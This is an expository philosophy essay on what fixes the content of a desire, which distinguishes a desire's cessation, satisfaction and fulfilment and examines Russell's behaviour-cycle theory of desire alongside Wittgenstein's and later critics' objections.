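# Cessation, satisfaction and fulfilment of a desire, and what fixes the content of a goal

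## What a desire is about, and what might settle it

A desire is the state of mind of someone who wants something, such as a drink, news of an old friend, or an end to a quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea, to illustrate what ordinarily goes with wanting. Nora tends to make herself a cup, and if she can't have one straight away she still feels the urge. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant. Her mind keeps drifting back to it, and tea seems to her like a good idea.

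These are all facts about what the desire does to Nora. What the desire is for seems to be a different sort of fact. An onlooker who sees her walk to the kettle may wonder whether she wants the tea, the warmth of the cup or ten minutes away from her desk. Most people would assume that this question has an answer. Philosophers have disagreed for about a century over what makes an answer correct.

### Content and proposition

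The content of a desire is what the desire is for. Philosophers usually state it in a that-clause, as in "Nora wants that she drinks a cup of tea soon." Nobody talks like this, but "Nora wants tea" leaves open whether she wants to drink the tea or just have it, and whether she wants it soon or some day. Presumably she wants to drink a cup soon, and a that-clause can express this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to an owl that wants a vole. It seems to be a fact that the owl wants to eat the vole soon, not merely to possess one some day.

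A that-clause expresses a proposition, something that can be true or false. Galileo's Italian sentence "La terra si muove" and the English "the earth moves" express the same proposition, which is true if and only if the earth moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* adds that a proposition has its truth condition necessarily. The words "the earth moves" might have meant that snow is white if English had developed differently, but the proposition that the earth moves could not have had a different truth condition. So if the content of Nora's desire is a proposition, the content itself determines what it would take for the world to be as she wants.

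A propositional attitude is a mental state, such as a belief or a desire, understood as an attitude towards a proposition. The attitude and its content, the proposition, can vary separately. Pia can hope that it will rain while her neighbour fears the same thing, and she can also hope that the trains are running. People rely on both attitude and content to predict what others will do. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, anyone who knows this will expect him to stay at home. If he wanted to meet her instead, the same belief would lead them to expect him to go.

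Some philosophers deny that every desire has a proposition as its content. They take "I want tea" at face value, as reporting a desire for an object, tea, with no hidden clause. Even "Jill wanted Jack to fall" is disputed. Some philosophers and linguists read it as "Jill wants that Jack falls", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* treats this reading as controversial. In *Ludwig’s Punch and Bertie’s Comeback*, Baumann explicitly assumes the propositional view and supports it with a short dialogue. Someone who wants a drink is asked what it is for, and might answer that it is to quench a thirst, to pour over somebody's head or to make the barkeeper happy, each of which expands "a drink" into a clause.

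Philosophers also disagree about what propositions are. Gottlob Frege, who with Bertrand Russell did most to bring the attitudes into modern philosophy, took propositions to be abstract objects outside space and time. Russell had helped develop the theory of propositions, but by 1918 he was writing that "obviously propositions are nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists several roles that philosophers give propositions, including being what people believe and being what sentences mean, and questions whether any one kind of thing could fill them all. An account of desire doesn't have to settle this. A reader who does not believe in propositions can follow Baumann and speak of what the that-clause specifies.

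A that-clause seldom gives the full content of a desire. Suppose Nora wants to drink a cup of tea soon, and does. If the tea turns out to be stale or laced with arsenic, she may protest that this isn't what she wanted. In another of Baumann's cases, Mary wants the quarrel between her friends to end, but it doesn't follow that she wants to end it by shooting them. Any content also leaves open some details that don't matter to the person, since someone who wants a ham sandwich can have it with the radio on or off. Strictly, then, a desire corresponds to a set of conditions, though it is harmless to speak of a single condition.

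Replacing one correct description of a thing with another can turn a true report of a desire into a false one. For example, Stephane may want a piece of the cake on the left without wanting a piece of the last cake the chef baked yesterday, even though they are the same cake, because Stephane may not know when the chef baked it.

### What separates a desire from a belief

Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. Suppose Nora wants to drink tea soon and believes that she will, so her desire and her belief have the same content. If the kettle breaks and she gets no tea, her belief was false and she ought to drop it. Nothing is wrong with her desire, and if anything ought to change, it is the kettle.

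The stock illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man has "butter" on his list and comes home with margarine, his mistake lies in what he did, and he would hardly correct it by changing the list to "margarine". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) sums up the case, he corrects it by altering the contents of the basket. If the detective's record does not match the basket, the detective alters the record.

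This picture has proved hard to turn into a definition. The American philosopher John Searle described it in terms of responsibility. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief is at fault, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the fault is "so to speak" the world's. He treated this notion as one that cannot be analysed further. Michael Smith tried to define it without appealing to fault. He proposed that a belief that *p* (where *p* is any proposition) tends to disappear when the believer perceives that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to bring *p* about.

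Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, thinks that both attempts fail. If the fault is moral, the two cases are not symmetrical, because we should give up false beliefs, but there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit somebody's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Smith's tendencies have exceptions on both sides. A person who wants a car to be red now will tend to lose that desire on seeing that it isn't, and a belief in a friend's innocence, after years of trust, can survive many appearances to the contrary. Frost would abandon the notion, and adds that Anscombe never held it. She was writing about intentions and orders, and comparing a mistake in judgment with a mistake in action. Others keep the notion and dispute its meaning. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, say that on the standard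 reading, a person should respond to a mismatch by acting to bring about what she wants, which already leans towards explaining desire by action.

We can distinguish Nora's desire from her belief with the weaker claim that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a desire is not defective just because it has not come true. Frost's objections do not apply to this claim, because they are directed at the further idea that a single relation, read in two directions, underlies both belief and desire.

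But even the weak contrast takes content for granted. Buying margarine was a mistake only because the word on the list was "butter". Direction of fit determines which side should change when there is a mismatch, but we must already know the content to know what would count as a mismatch. Unlike a shopping list, a desire, or at least an owl's desire, has no words that specify its content.

### Two families of answer

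Baumann contrasts two accounts of what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. Several related theories support each account.

One family of theories explains the content of a desire by causes and effects. Fred feels cold, goes over to the heater and soon feels warm. Some state of Fred started the movement, and getting warm ended that state, so getting warm is what he wanted. The explanation doesn't involve a proposition. On this view, the content of Fred's desire consists entirely in what starts and stops his behaviour, so an observer who knew enough about those causes would know the content. The family includes Russell's 1921 theory, on which a desire is for whatever ends it, and later theories that appeal to dispositions to act, to learning or to biological function. A theory of this kind is a motivational account if, on that theory, a desire is a state that drives or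 disposes an agent to act, and this causal role fixes its content.

The other family of theories starts from the proposition. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, the content of her desire is that she gets a ham sandwich. The desire itself specifies what would make its content true, as a belief does, so we do not discover its content by feeding her various things and seeing which one quietens her. Ludwig Wittgenstein defended this answer against theories like Russell's. Its defenders can allow that Annie's behaviour is excellent evidence of what she wants, but they deny that the behaviour, or what stops it, determines what she wants.

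The two answers tend to agree in ordinary life, so it is easy to miss that there are two. Suppose Annie is hungry and loves ham sandwiches. Getting one makes the content of her desire true, leaves her contented, and is followed by the end of the desire, but these are three separate events. Baumann thinks there is one type of mental state and two views about where its content comes from, and finds it implausible to reconcile the answers by positing two kinds of desire, perhaps one in owls and another in people who can talk.

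This division differs from the more familiar one in Lauria and Deonna, who sort theories by what they take a desire to be. On the motivational conception, to want to hear a symphony is to be inclined to hear it. On the evaluative conception, which goes back at least to Aristotle, to want to swim in the river is to represent the swim as good in some way. An evaluative theorist may be right about what makes a state a desire, but she starts with a state that already represents a swim, which leaves unexplained how it came to represent that rather than something else. A motivational theorist hopes to answer both questions at once. On her view, the inclination to act makes the state a desire, and what it is an inclination to do makes it a desire for a swim.

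### Why look to what a desire makes people do

On the motivational conception, a desire is, roughly, for whatever it makes you do. Lauria and Deonna call this conception the main dogma about desire, one that most philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have assumed and few have defended in detail. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and a theory could easily grow out of that remark, since people work out what others want largely by watching what they try to get, and start doing so long before they have any theories.

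The causal approach also covers animals. Rats avoid cats and seek out other rats, and it would be odd to deny that they want to. It is much less clear that a rat can think of something as good, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for evaluative theories. It is also unclear whether a rat can grasp a proposition. Baumann remarks that if desires specify their own contents, they may be sophisticated states that require mastery of a language. The causal theory requires only that a creature have inner states that set it moving and outcomes that bring it to rest, and rats meet that requirement.

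Theorists also don't have to rely on what people can report about their own desires. Someone may want for months to propose to a partner and think of it only now and then. If Freud was roughly right, some desires never become conscious without a therapist's help. Other people can sometimes recognise what a person wants better than she can, especially, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, when the truth would embarrass or pain her. These cases are hard to explain if a desire gets its content from its owner's awareness of it. They are to be expected if the content depends on what the desire leads her to do, because her friends can observe that as well as she can.

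The main appeal of a causal theory of content is that it might explain content in natural terms. If propositions are abstract objects, as Frege thought, and abstract objects cause nothing, as is usually assumed, it is hard to see what a proposition could have to do with a hand reaching for a kettle. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind and cognitive science, thought that one of the main tasks of his subject was to explain how a state that is about something can also move a body. A causal theory makes this task look easier, because it holds that what a state is about consists in how it moves the body and where the movement ends. A biologist can study a lack of food, the restlessness it causes and the meal that stops the restlessness without first deciding what the animal has in mind. If the content of a desire consists in some pattern among such facts, then it is a natural phenomenon, like hunger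 and digestion.

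## Cessation, satisfaction and fulfilment told apart

A meal that stops an animal's restlessness usually also satisfies it and gives it what it wanted, as the ham sandwich did for Annie. But the three don't always occur together, so anyone who explains the content of a desire by what ends it needs to say which of them matters. In his 2020 paper on Russell and Wittgenstein, Baumann argues that a theory like Russell's needs to distinguish at least the cessation, the satisfaction and the fulfilment of a desire. Cessation and satisfaction happen in the agent, while fulfilment is a relation between the content of the desire and the world that may hold without the agent knowing it.

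### What each word means

A desire ceases when it goes away, for whatever reason. In Baumann's example, a man wants spaghetti carbonara but finally gives up on getting it. His desire fades, though he has eaten no carbonara and enjoyed nothing. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, takes a more drastic case from earlier writers, a pill that erases the desire to eat. The pill ends the desire but does not seem to satisfy it.

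A desire can lie idle without ceasing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months, though for most of that time the desire is at the back of his mind. Philosophers call a desire "standing" while it lies idle and "occurrent" while it plays some role in a person's thoughts, feelings or actions. Some hold that only occurrent desires are real, which would seem to mean that Ben's desire ends whenever something distracts him from it. But standing desires help explain some things, such as why Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen. She already wanted to know what tea was there, even if she wasn't thinking about tea when she walked in.

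Satisfaction is the agent's being relieved or pleased as a result of what the desire led it to do. If somebody secretly puts a substance in a man's coffee that makes him very happy, Baumann does not count this as satisfaction, because the man did nothing to bring it about. Nor does he count the relief when a falling branch happens to scratch an itchy elbow. The coffee case would count if the man pulled unhappy faces on purpose until a friend put something in his coffee, because his own discomfort and behaviour would then have produced the relief.

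This definition suits hunger and itches better than it suits a football supporter who wants her team to win. She can do nothing about the result, so her delight when they win doesn't count as satisfaction, even though that would be a natural word for it. Feinberg's definition, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, covers her. He adopts the distinction the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross drew in 1939 between want-fulfilment and want-satisfaction, and defines satisfaction as the contentment people normally feel when they believe they have got what they wanted. But this leaves out anyone who is content with something she knows to be a substitute. Baumann's definition ties satisfaction to behaviour, so it is more useful for testing theories that start from behaviour.

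A desire is fulfilled when its content is true. According to Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the desired state of affairs only has to occur, and the person need not know about it or feel anything. He uses an example from Derek Parfit, in which a woman meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and he does recover. Her desire is fulfilled, though nothing has changed in her. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery made her life go better. Philosophers still argue about whether such a fulfilment does her any good, but both sides agree that it took place.

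A desire can even be fulfilled after the person who had it has died. People want their good name to last, their political cause to triumph or their families to flourish, and Feinberg points out that events can fulfil or thwart these wants when it is too late for the person to feel satisfied or disappointed. Shaw reports a doubt based on some causal theories, on which a state has content only if it exists and can stand in causal relations to its surroundings. A dead campaigner's desire would then have no content for later events to make true. A causal theorist could perhaps answer that the campaigner's life fixed what she wanted, and that later events determine only whether it came about.

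### Six combinations

Cessation, satisfaction and fulfilment can each be present or absent, which in principle gives eight combinations. Baumann holds that satisfaction is a special case of cessation, so a desire cannot be satisfied and still continue. If he is right, the two combinations that have satisfaction without cessation are impossible, and six remain.

| Case | Ceased? | Satisfied? | Fulfilled? |
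|---|---|---|---|
| Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one and is content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annie eats a cheese sandwich instead and is content with that | Yes | Yes | No |
| A diner gives up on having spaghetti carbonara today | Yes | No | No |
| A woman stops hoping that a stranger will recover, unaware that he already has | Yes | No | Yes |
| She goes on hoping, unaware that he has recovered | No | No | Yes |
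| She goes on hoping, and he is still ill | No | No | No |

The cheese sandwich is the easiest of these cases to dispute. Shaw ties one sense of "satisfaction" to how a desire normally ends. A desire to eat normally ends through eating and the bodily mechanisms that make people feel they have had enough. He finds it plausible that when a desire ends normally, its content is true. If so, cheese cannot satisfy a desire for ham. One could instead say that Annie had two desires, and that the cheese fulfilled and satisfied her desire to eat something while her desire to eat ham lapsed.

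But there is another way to be satisfied without fulfilment. Feinberg notes that people can be contented because somebody has falsely led them to believe they got what they wanted. Suppose Annie's sandwich contains a convincing imitation of ham and she never finds out. She is content partly because she thinks she has eaten ham, so a separate desire just to eat something does not fully explain her contentment. Shaw might deny that her desire for ham ended normally, but then he would be using a stricter notion of satisfaction than being pleased with the result.

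The order of events matters in the fourth case, where the stranger recovers before the woman stops hoping. If she had stopped first, it would be less clear that his recovery fulfilled a desire she no longer had. The question is especially difficult for desires that seem conditional on their own persistence, such as a passing wish for a swim.

The combination of answers is the same for disappointment as for this case. In another of Baumann's variations, Annie eats the ham sandwich she wanted and regrets it. Feinberg thinks that when people are disappointed, their desire was often rash or their expectations unrealistic. But sometimes a person achieves a goal, still thinks it was worth pursuing, and feels only tired and sad, or nothing much. Some people may react this way by temperament.

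A desire can also persist after it has come true even when the person knows that it has. Shaw describes an insatiable desire to eat, which continues while the person is eating. Its content is true, but the desire does not end in the normal way.

### Whether satisfaction always ends a desire

Baumann's claim that satisfaction is a kind of cessation seems to conflict with an everyday experience. Someone wants a salted nut, eats one with pleasure, and now wants nuts more than before. Her desire led her to do something that pleased her, which is what satisfaction was supposed to be, but the desire grew instead of ceasing.

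The obvious reply is that she has had two desires. Her desire for a nut ended when she ate it, and the taste started a desire for another. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, gives a similar account of chocolate. He holds that a person who loves chocolate has a liking, which disposes her to form desires to eat it. Each desire vanishes once she has eaten some, and the next is a different desire even if its content is much the same. The liking lasts throughout, but he denies that it is a desire, because it does not keep her eating once the current desire has gone.

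The reply has to change if the person with the nuts wanted a bowlful from the start. In that case, the pleasure of eating one nut came on the way to satisfaction, and her desire for a bowlful was still unsatisfied.

Both replies preserve Baumann's claim, but both count desires by their contents. Seeing a hand go back to the dish is not enough to tell whether one desire is continuing or several are following each other. So before using either reply, a philosopher who hopes to derive a desire's content from where it ends would need some other way to tell where one desire stops and the next begins.

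The insatiable eater raises a further difficulty, because he may enjoy every mouthful. A reviewer suggested to Shaw that such a person also has an unmet desire to feel full. Shaw doubts that a desire to eat always comes with a desire to feel full. People who know that dinner is coming can quell the desire to eat with a snack that doesn't fill them up. If the eater has only the desire to eat, acting on it pleases him but doesn't end it, which looks like satisfaction without cessation.

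Baumann describes satisfaction as being pleased or being relieved of discomfort. Relief requires the discomfort to stop or at least ease, but someone can be pleased without anything stopping. Baumann can keep his claim by making the end of the desire part of what he means by satisfaction, which is probably the best way to read him. The claim is then true by definition and the six cases stand, but pleasure in what a desire led someone to do is no longer enough to show that the desire was satisfied.

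### The death of desire

A desire usually ends when its owner believes it has been fulfilled, but fulfilment does not end it by itself. Pineda-Oliva's example is a man who wants to speak to his boss about a pay rise. Once he knows or believes that he has done so, he stops wanting to. Philosophers call this the "death of desire" principle. In its moderate form, it holds that in standard cases a desire ends when its owner starts to believe that its content is true. Pineda-Oliva finds the principle in Plato, Aquinas, Descartes, Locke and Hobbes, and adds that most philosophers now working on desire accept it.

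The principle depends on what the person believes, whether or not the belief is true. The woman who wants the stranger to recover will probably go on wanting it until she hears that he has, and a false report would end her desire too.

People who want to keep what they have seem to be counterexamples to the principle. Someone in good health may want a long and healthy life, and knowing that she is healthy doesn't weaken the desire. One response is that the principle only describes most desires. Pineda-Oliva thinks this may not be enough, since desires of this kind are common. He prefers to say that the desire for a long and healthy life takes a lifetime to come true. Things are going as she wants so far, but she cannot yet believe that she has what she wants, because it is not yet complete. The same reply covers a woman who wants to keep the house she owns, since she wants to have it next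 year as well and doesn't yet know that she will.

The reply is less convincing when the content concerns only the present. Suppose a man is lying in the sun and there is nowhere he would rather be. We would naturally say that he wants to be there, even though he knows that he is. Pineda-Oliva reports that Graham Oddie, who defends an evaluative theory of desire, would allow for this by distinguishing "thin" from "prospective" desires. To desire something thinly is to prefer that it be so rather than not, and a person can still have a thin desire after learning that it has come true. A prospective desire is a thin desire whose owner is also uncertain whether the thing is or will be so, and Oddie applies the principle only to prospective desires.

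Pineda-Oliva rejects this partly because a person forced to choose between two things she dislikes may prefer one of them without wanting it. This is a fair objection to treating desires as preferences. He also complains that Oddie makes the principle true by stipulation, when it ought to follow from the nature of desire. But his own treatment of chocolate is open to a similar complaint. He argues that the lasting liking is not a desire, since it does not itself motivate, but whether desires are essentially motivations is the question in dispute.

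The principle is most secure for desires to bring something about, since a person who thinks the thing is done has nothing left to do. It is doubtful for everything else people call wanting. Even for desires to bring something about, we cannot use the principle to infer a desire's content from its ending. The man who thinks he has spoken to his boss loses his desire because he thinks he has done what he wanted, but the diner who gave up on carbonara lost the desire without thinking it had been met.

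### The vocabulary of other authors

Baumann notes that writers on desire do not agree on how to use "fulfilment" and "satisfaction". Confusion most often arises because many of them write "satisfied" where he writes "fulfilled". In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, Farokhi Kakesh (2023) describes a well-established view that a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* obtains. He calls this view purely semantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "satisfy" in the same way when discussing which state of affairs would satisfy Nora's desire for tea. Nora need not enjoy the tea for her desire to be satisfied in this sense.

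Heathwood uses "satisfaction" and "fulfilment" interchangeably and gives "desire satisfactionism" as another name for the desire-fulfilment theory, which holds that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well. But in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, he identifies pleasure with "the subjective satisfaction of desire". The word "subjective" matters here because a desire can be fulfilled without giving its owner any pleasure.

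Shaw attributes part of the trouble to phrases like "Tom's desire", which can refer either to what Tom wants or to his wanting it. The phrase refers to what he wants in "Tom's desire is unattainable" and to his wanting in "Tom's desire is intense". Shaw therefore separates three senses of "satisfied". What Tom wants is satisfied if it is true. His wanting is satisfied in one sense if its content is true, and in another if it ends in the normal way.

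Writers use the opposite words just as inconsistently. On the standard view, as Shaw states it, a desire is frustrated whenever its content is false, regardless of what anyone feels. Feinberg calls such a desire "thwarted" and keeps "frustration" for the feeling of someone who believes her desire has been thwarted.

The problem arises in German as well as English. Wittgenstein wrote in German of a wish's being *befriedigt*. Baumann points out that this word, when applied to a wish, means that the wish comes true, although it looks as if it should mean that the person is contented. In the *Blue Book*, a set of notes he dictated in English, Wittgenstein used "satisfied" both ways in a single sentence. After discussing someone who wishes for an apple and finds that a pear has satisfied him, he concluded that I may "become satisfied without my wish having been satisfied". The person who eats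 the pear is content, but his wish for an apple has not come true.

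## Russell's theory that a desire is for whatever ends it

Wittgenstein aimed his example of the apple and the pear at Russell's theory that a desire is for whatever ends it. The theory rules out such a case, because it implies that if a pear quiets a man's wish, he was wishing for a pear, or at least for something a pear supplies. Russell (1921) devotes a lecture to the theory, "Desire and Feeling", in *The Analysis of Mind*. He had published a version in the *Athenaeum*, a London magazine, in 1919, and he repeated the theory in *An Outline of Philosophy* in 1927.

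Russell wants to replace what he takes to be most people's view, that a desire is an attitude towards something imagined and that the person acts to get it. On this view, "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" express the same content, an image of rain, with a different feeling towards it. He concedes that logic can't refute this view, but hopes to collect facts that make it less and less plausible, until it is easier to give up than to keep.

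Some of Russell's reasons for the theory have little to do with desire. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano had held that every mental phenomenon has an object, and that nothing more basic explains this. Russell had agreed until shortly before the lectures. By 1921 he believed that mind and matter both consist of the same neutral stuff, a view called neutral monism, and that a mind contains only sensations and images. He therefore needed an account of desire that didn't treat its having an object as a basic fact.

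Najjar argues in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"* that Russell attacks a straw man, because ordinary people readily admit that they sometimes don't know what they want. He thinks the attack works better against Brentano, who held that everything mental is conscious.

### Behaviour-cycles

People can easily tell from what a familiar animal does whether it is hungry or frightened. Russell thinks they can also predict what it will do next without first working out its state of mind, as most would say they do. If it has spent the last minute behaving in the way people call hungry, it will probably go on doing so unless it finds food or something scares it. From this he thinks it "an easy step" to saying that the animal's desire just is a pattern in what it does. The step is bigger than he suggests, because behaviour could be people's only evidence of a desire without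 being the desire itself, just as a rash may be a doctor's only evidence of measles without being the disease.

Russell first defines his terms using only what an onlooker can observe. A behaviour-cycle is a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing temporary rest. The animal desires this purpose while the cycle is in progress.

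For Russell, a sensation or other mental occurrence has the property of discomfort if it causes movements that tend to produce some change in which the occurrence stops. It has the property of pleasure if it causes no movement, or only movements that tend to prolong it. Russell sees no way to decide whether discomfort and pleasure are also qualities that we feel, so he defines them by their effects, which are the same either way.

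By the end of the lecture, Russell uses "desire" in a slightly different sense, to refer to the uncomfortable occurrence that starts the cycle. The desire is for the state of affairs that brings rest. Baumann suggests that this shift is harmless if we read a statement about a particular desire as true under the same conditions as a statement about a particular behaviour-cycle.

We can apply the definitions to a hungry dog. The dog feels discomfort, which makes it restless. It goes to places where it has often found food, and it sniffs about. Once it is near enough to smell a bone, it runs over and eats. If there is enough to eat, the discomfort stops, and the dog lies down and perhaps falls asleep. The cycle runs from the first restless movement to the last mouthful. Its purpose is getting enough food, because that ends it, and the sleep is the rest that follows. So we can say the dog wanted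 food without supposing that it pictured any. Any food can end hunger, but Russell adds that the sight of a particular piece can start a desire that only eating that piece will end.

### Two arguments against starting from the thought of an object

Russell argues that the dog need not have been set moving by a thought of food, and gives the example of a nesting bird. Birds mate, build a nest, lay eggs, sit on them and feed the young until they are grown, and he counts all this as one behaviour-cycle. A bird doing it for the first time cannot foresee how it will end, so each act must be driven by its own impulse rather than by a thought of the outcome. He thinks the same is true of primitive desire in people. Someone absorbed in a book may eat without noticing and stop when she is no longer hungry, just as she would if she were paying attention.

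The bird shows that an animal can carry out a long and useful series of actions without any thought of the result, but not that a man who books a restaurant for next month has no thought of dinner. Russell allows that reflective people sometimes learn what will relieve their discomfort, so that the discomfort makes them think of the remedy, but he insists that the discomfort is still what moves them. This is plausible for someone who is hungry now, but the man booking the restaurant may have just eaten and feel no hunger.

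The second argument comes from psychoanalysis. Psychoanalysts had described many people who say that they want one thing while acting in ways that lead to another. Russell's example is punishment. People have an impulse to hurt those they hate. They come to believe that the people they hate are wicked and that punishment will reform them, so they can act on the impulse while thinking that they are leading sinners to repentance. Russell takes the severity of the criminal law as evidence, since a law that really aimed at reform would have been milder. He thinks that most of these people aren't hiding their vindictive impulses from themselves but have never discovered them, just as most people have never discovered the exponential theorem.

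Griffin (2015) writes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that psychoanalysis probably influenced the theory more than behaviourism did. He adds that the First World War had already changed Russell's view of human motives. Russell had supposed that most people liked money better than almost anything else, but the war convinced him that they liked destruction even better.

If Russell is right about punishment, people can be badly wrong about their own desires. But that doesn't settle what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. A defender of propositional content can say that the punisher unknowingly desires that the criminal suffer. The psychoanalysts usually said something similar.

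### Conscious desire and secondary desires

Russell defines a conscious desire as one accompanied by a true belief about its purpose, the state of affairs that will bring rest and end the discomfort. Without such a belief, the desire is unconscious, as all primitive desire is. Only experience can show what will stop a discomfort, so people have to find out what they want, and they can get it wrong. Mistakes are rare with hunger, which everyone has relieved many times, but common with erotic desire in people who have little experience of satisfying it. Civilised life makes mistakes more likely, because people who hold back their impulses never learn where those impulses would have led.

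According to Baumann, Russell's theory implies that people know their own desires as they know other people's, by observing behaviour and inferring the desire behind it. If Nora says that she wants tea, she is predicting what will end her desire, and a friend who has watched her for years might predict it better. Wittgenstein objected that saying what one would like is not such a prediction.

False beliefs about desires also create new desires. Russell imagines someone whose lover has jilted him and wounded his vanity. His natural desire is that of the rejected lover in John Donne's poem, who promises to come back as a ghost and never give the lady a moment's peace. But the man is too vain to admit how badly he is hurt, and he thinks himself too civilised for revenge. He feels restless without knowing why, and eventually concludes, wrongly, that the cause is a desire to go round the world.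 Believing that one wants something one doesn't have is normally uncomfortable, so this belief causes a second discomfort, which does send him abroad.

Russell calls the desire to travel secondary and the desire for revenge primary. Travelling ends the discomfort that came from the belief, but the original discomfort remains, so the man finds the East less fascinating than he had hoped. When he is drunk or half asleep, he says things meant to hurt the woman. He then hears that somebody has jilted her in turn. He believes he feels sincere sympathy, but he suddenly takes much more pleasure in tropical islands and Chinese art. Russell thinks people believe in the vanity of human wishes because of disappointments like the earlier one. The vain wishes are the secondary ones, which people have mistaken for primary ones.

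The example is persuasive, but it fits the definitions badly. The news that relieves the man is not a result of anything he did. A behaviour-cycle is supposed to consist of movements that tend to cause its purpose, and sailing round the world doesn't tend to cause anyone to be jilted. To identify the primary desire as a desire for revenge, we have to ask what ends the discomfort and ignore where his movements were leading. The secondary desire raises a different problem. It seems to be a desire for travel because the man believes he wants to travel, so its object apparently comes from the content of that belief. Here the theory of desire depends on the separate account of belief that Russell gives in later lectures.

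Russell also uses secondary desires to explain wishful thinking. People want to be universally admired, and they want the universe to bring ultimate happiness to everyone except their enemies. They cannot achieve these things, but they can get much of the satisfaction by believing that they are true or will come true. Russell calls this a desire for beliefs, and says that we name it vanity, optimism or religion depending on the belief. He thinks this desire is also why powerful people have punished blasphemy and seditious libel.

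Russell says that such beliefs never completely remove the original discomfort, and his theory depends on this. If a man's belief that everyone admired him completely ended his restlessness, then by Russell's definition he would have wanted the belief, and we could no longer say that he had wanted admiration and got only a comforting illusion.

### The river and the falling animal

Russell notices that his description of animal behaviour also seems to fit things that have no desires. A river keeps moving until it reaches the sea, or a place it cannot leave without going uphill, so one might say that it "desires" the sea. He answers that we don't say this because the laws of physics explain how water moves. He admits that if we knew more about animals, we might find that physics and chemistry explain their behaviour too, and might then stop attributing desires to them. He thinks that animals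 and dead matter differ in degree, as far as ordinary observation goes.

An animal that falls off a cliff is a harder case for Russell's theory. It may struggle desperately in the air until it hits the ground, and if the fall kills it, it then lies still. Russell treats restless movement followed by rest as the mark of a desire, so by his account the animal seems to have desired to hit the ground.

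The first of Russell's two reasons for denying this is that the fall is obviously mechanical. However much the animal struggles, its centre of gravity moves as it would if the animal were dead. In an earlier lecture, he calls a movement vital when a small stimulus releases energy stored in a living body, as a spark sets off dynamite. A movement is mechanical when the body moves like any other load, as dynamite does when carried in a cart. The distinction is supposed to hold even if physics explains both kinds of movement. Baumann still wonders how Russell would exclude a thermostat. A small signal from a thermostat releases the energy stored in a boiler's fuel, so Russell would have to appeal to more than stored energy, such as the nervous system or discomfort. Critics also doubt that he can define an accident without already knowing what the animal wanted.

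His second reason is that an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it. This reason concerns the outcome's effect on the animal's later behaviour, not how the movement ended, so it anticipates theories that derive the content of desires from reinforcement. Russell had already discussed experiments on learning by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. A hungry cat in a cage makes random movements until it happens to lift the latch and reach the food outside. Over the following days it gets out faster, until it goes straight to the latch. According to Thorndike's Law of Effect, responses closely followed by satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, and those followed by discomfort become less likely.

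Russell accepts the law but doesn't include it in his definition of purpose. He uses repetition only to exclude the falling animal, and says there may be other reasons for excluding it. Repetition also has difficulties as a test of desire. Griffin points out that an animal stunned by a fall may get up and fall again several times, and that a mountaineer who wants to be the first to climb a peak can succeed only once.

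### Feelings and images

Much of this sounds like behaviourism, the school of psychology that confined itself to observable behaviour, but Russell's theory includes mental occurrences. John B. Watson, the leading behaviourist, wanted psychologists to stop using words such as "consciousness" and "imagery". Hatfield (2022), in *Russell and Behaviorism*, quotes Russell's reply that it seems impossible to deny that mental images occur. Hatfield also compares Russell's definitions of discomfort and pleasure with their source in Thorndike, whose definitions don't mention mental occurrences. Russell makes discomfort and pleasure properties of such occurrences.

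The cycle begins with a sensation, and a conscious desire also includes a belief. Russell uses these mental terms deliberately, because as a neutral monist he thinks sensations are as much a part of the world as movements are. The 1986 dissertation *A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire* argues that critics who find the theory too behaviouristic have ignored his neutral monism. Russell's theory isn't pure behaviourism, but it still makes what a desire is for depend on what stops a process, whether that process is a movement or a discomfort.

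### Purpose as a kind of cessation

Russell's "purpose" corresponds to cessation, rather than satisfaction or fulfilment. It is narrower than cessation in general, because the purpose is whatever ends the behaviour, and the discomfort behind it, when nothing interrupts. It also applies only to desires that are producing behaviour. Ben wanted new skates for months, but for most of that time no behaviour-cycle was in progress, and by the first set of definitions he didn't want the skates when there was no cycle.

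Baumann describes the content of a desire, on Russell's theory, as its satisfaction condition, although he thinks Russell's notion of satisfaction is too broad. The requirement that a cycle end in pleasure makes "purpose" look like satisfaction, but satisfaction in the sense of being relieved or pleased requires more than pleasure in Russell's sense. An occurrence has pleasure in his sense if it merely causes no movement, so a man who sits staring at a wall, feeling nothing much, counts as having a pleasant experience.

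Russell has no notion of fulfilment separate from the ending of a desire. If Annie wants a ham sandwich but a cheese one ends her desire, he has to say that she wanted food, or something else that both sandwiches provide. The diner who gives up on carbonara is harder to describe. Russell has to say either that a new behaviour-cycle interrupted the diner's search or that he wanted whatever brought him to rest.

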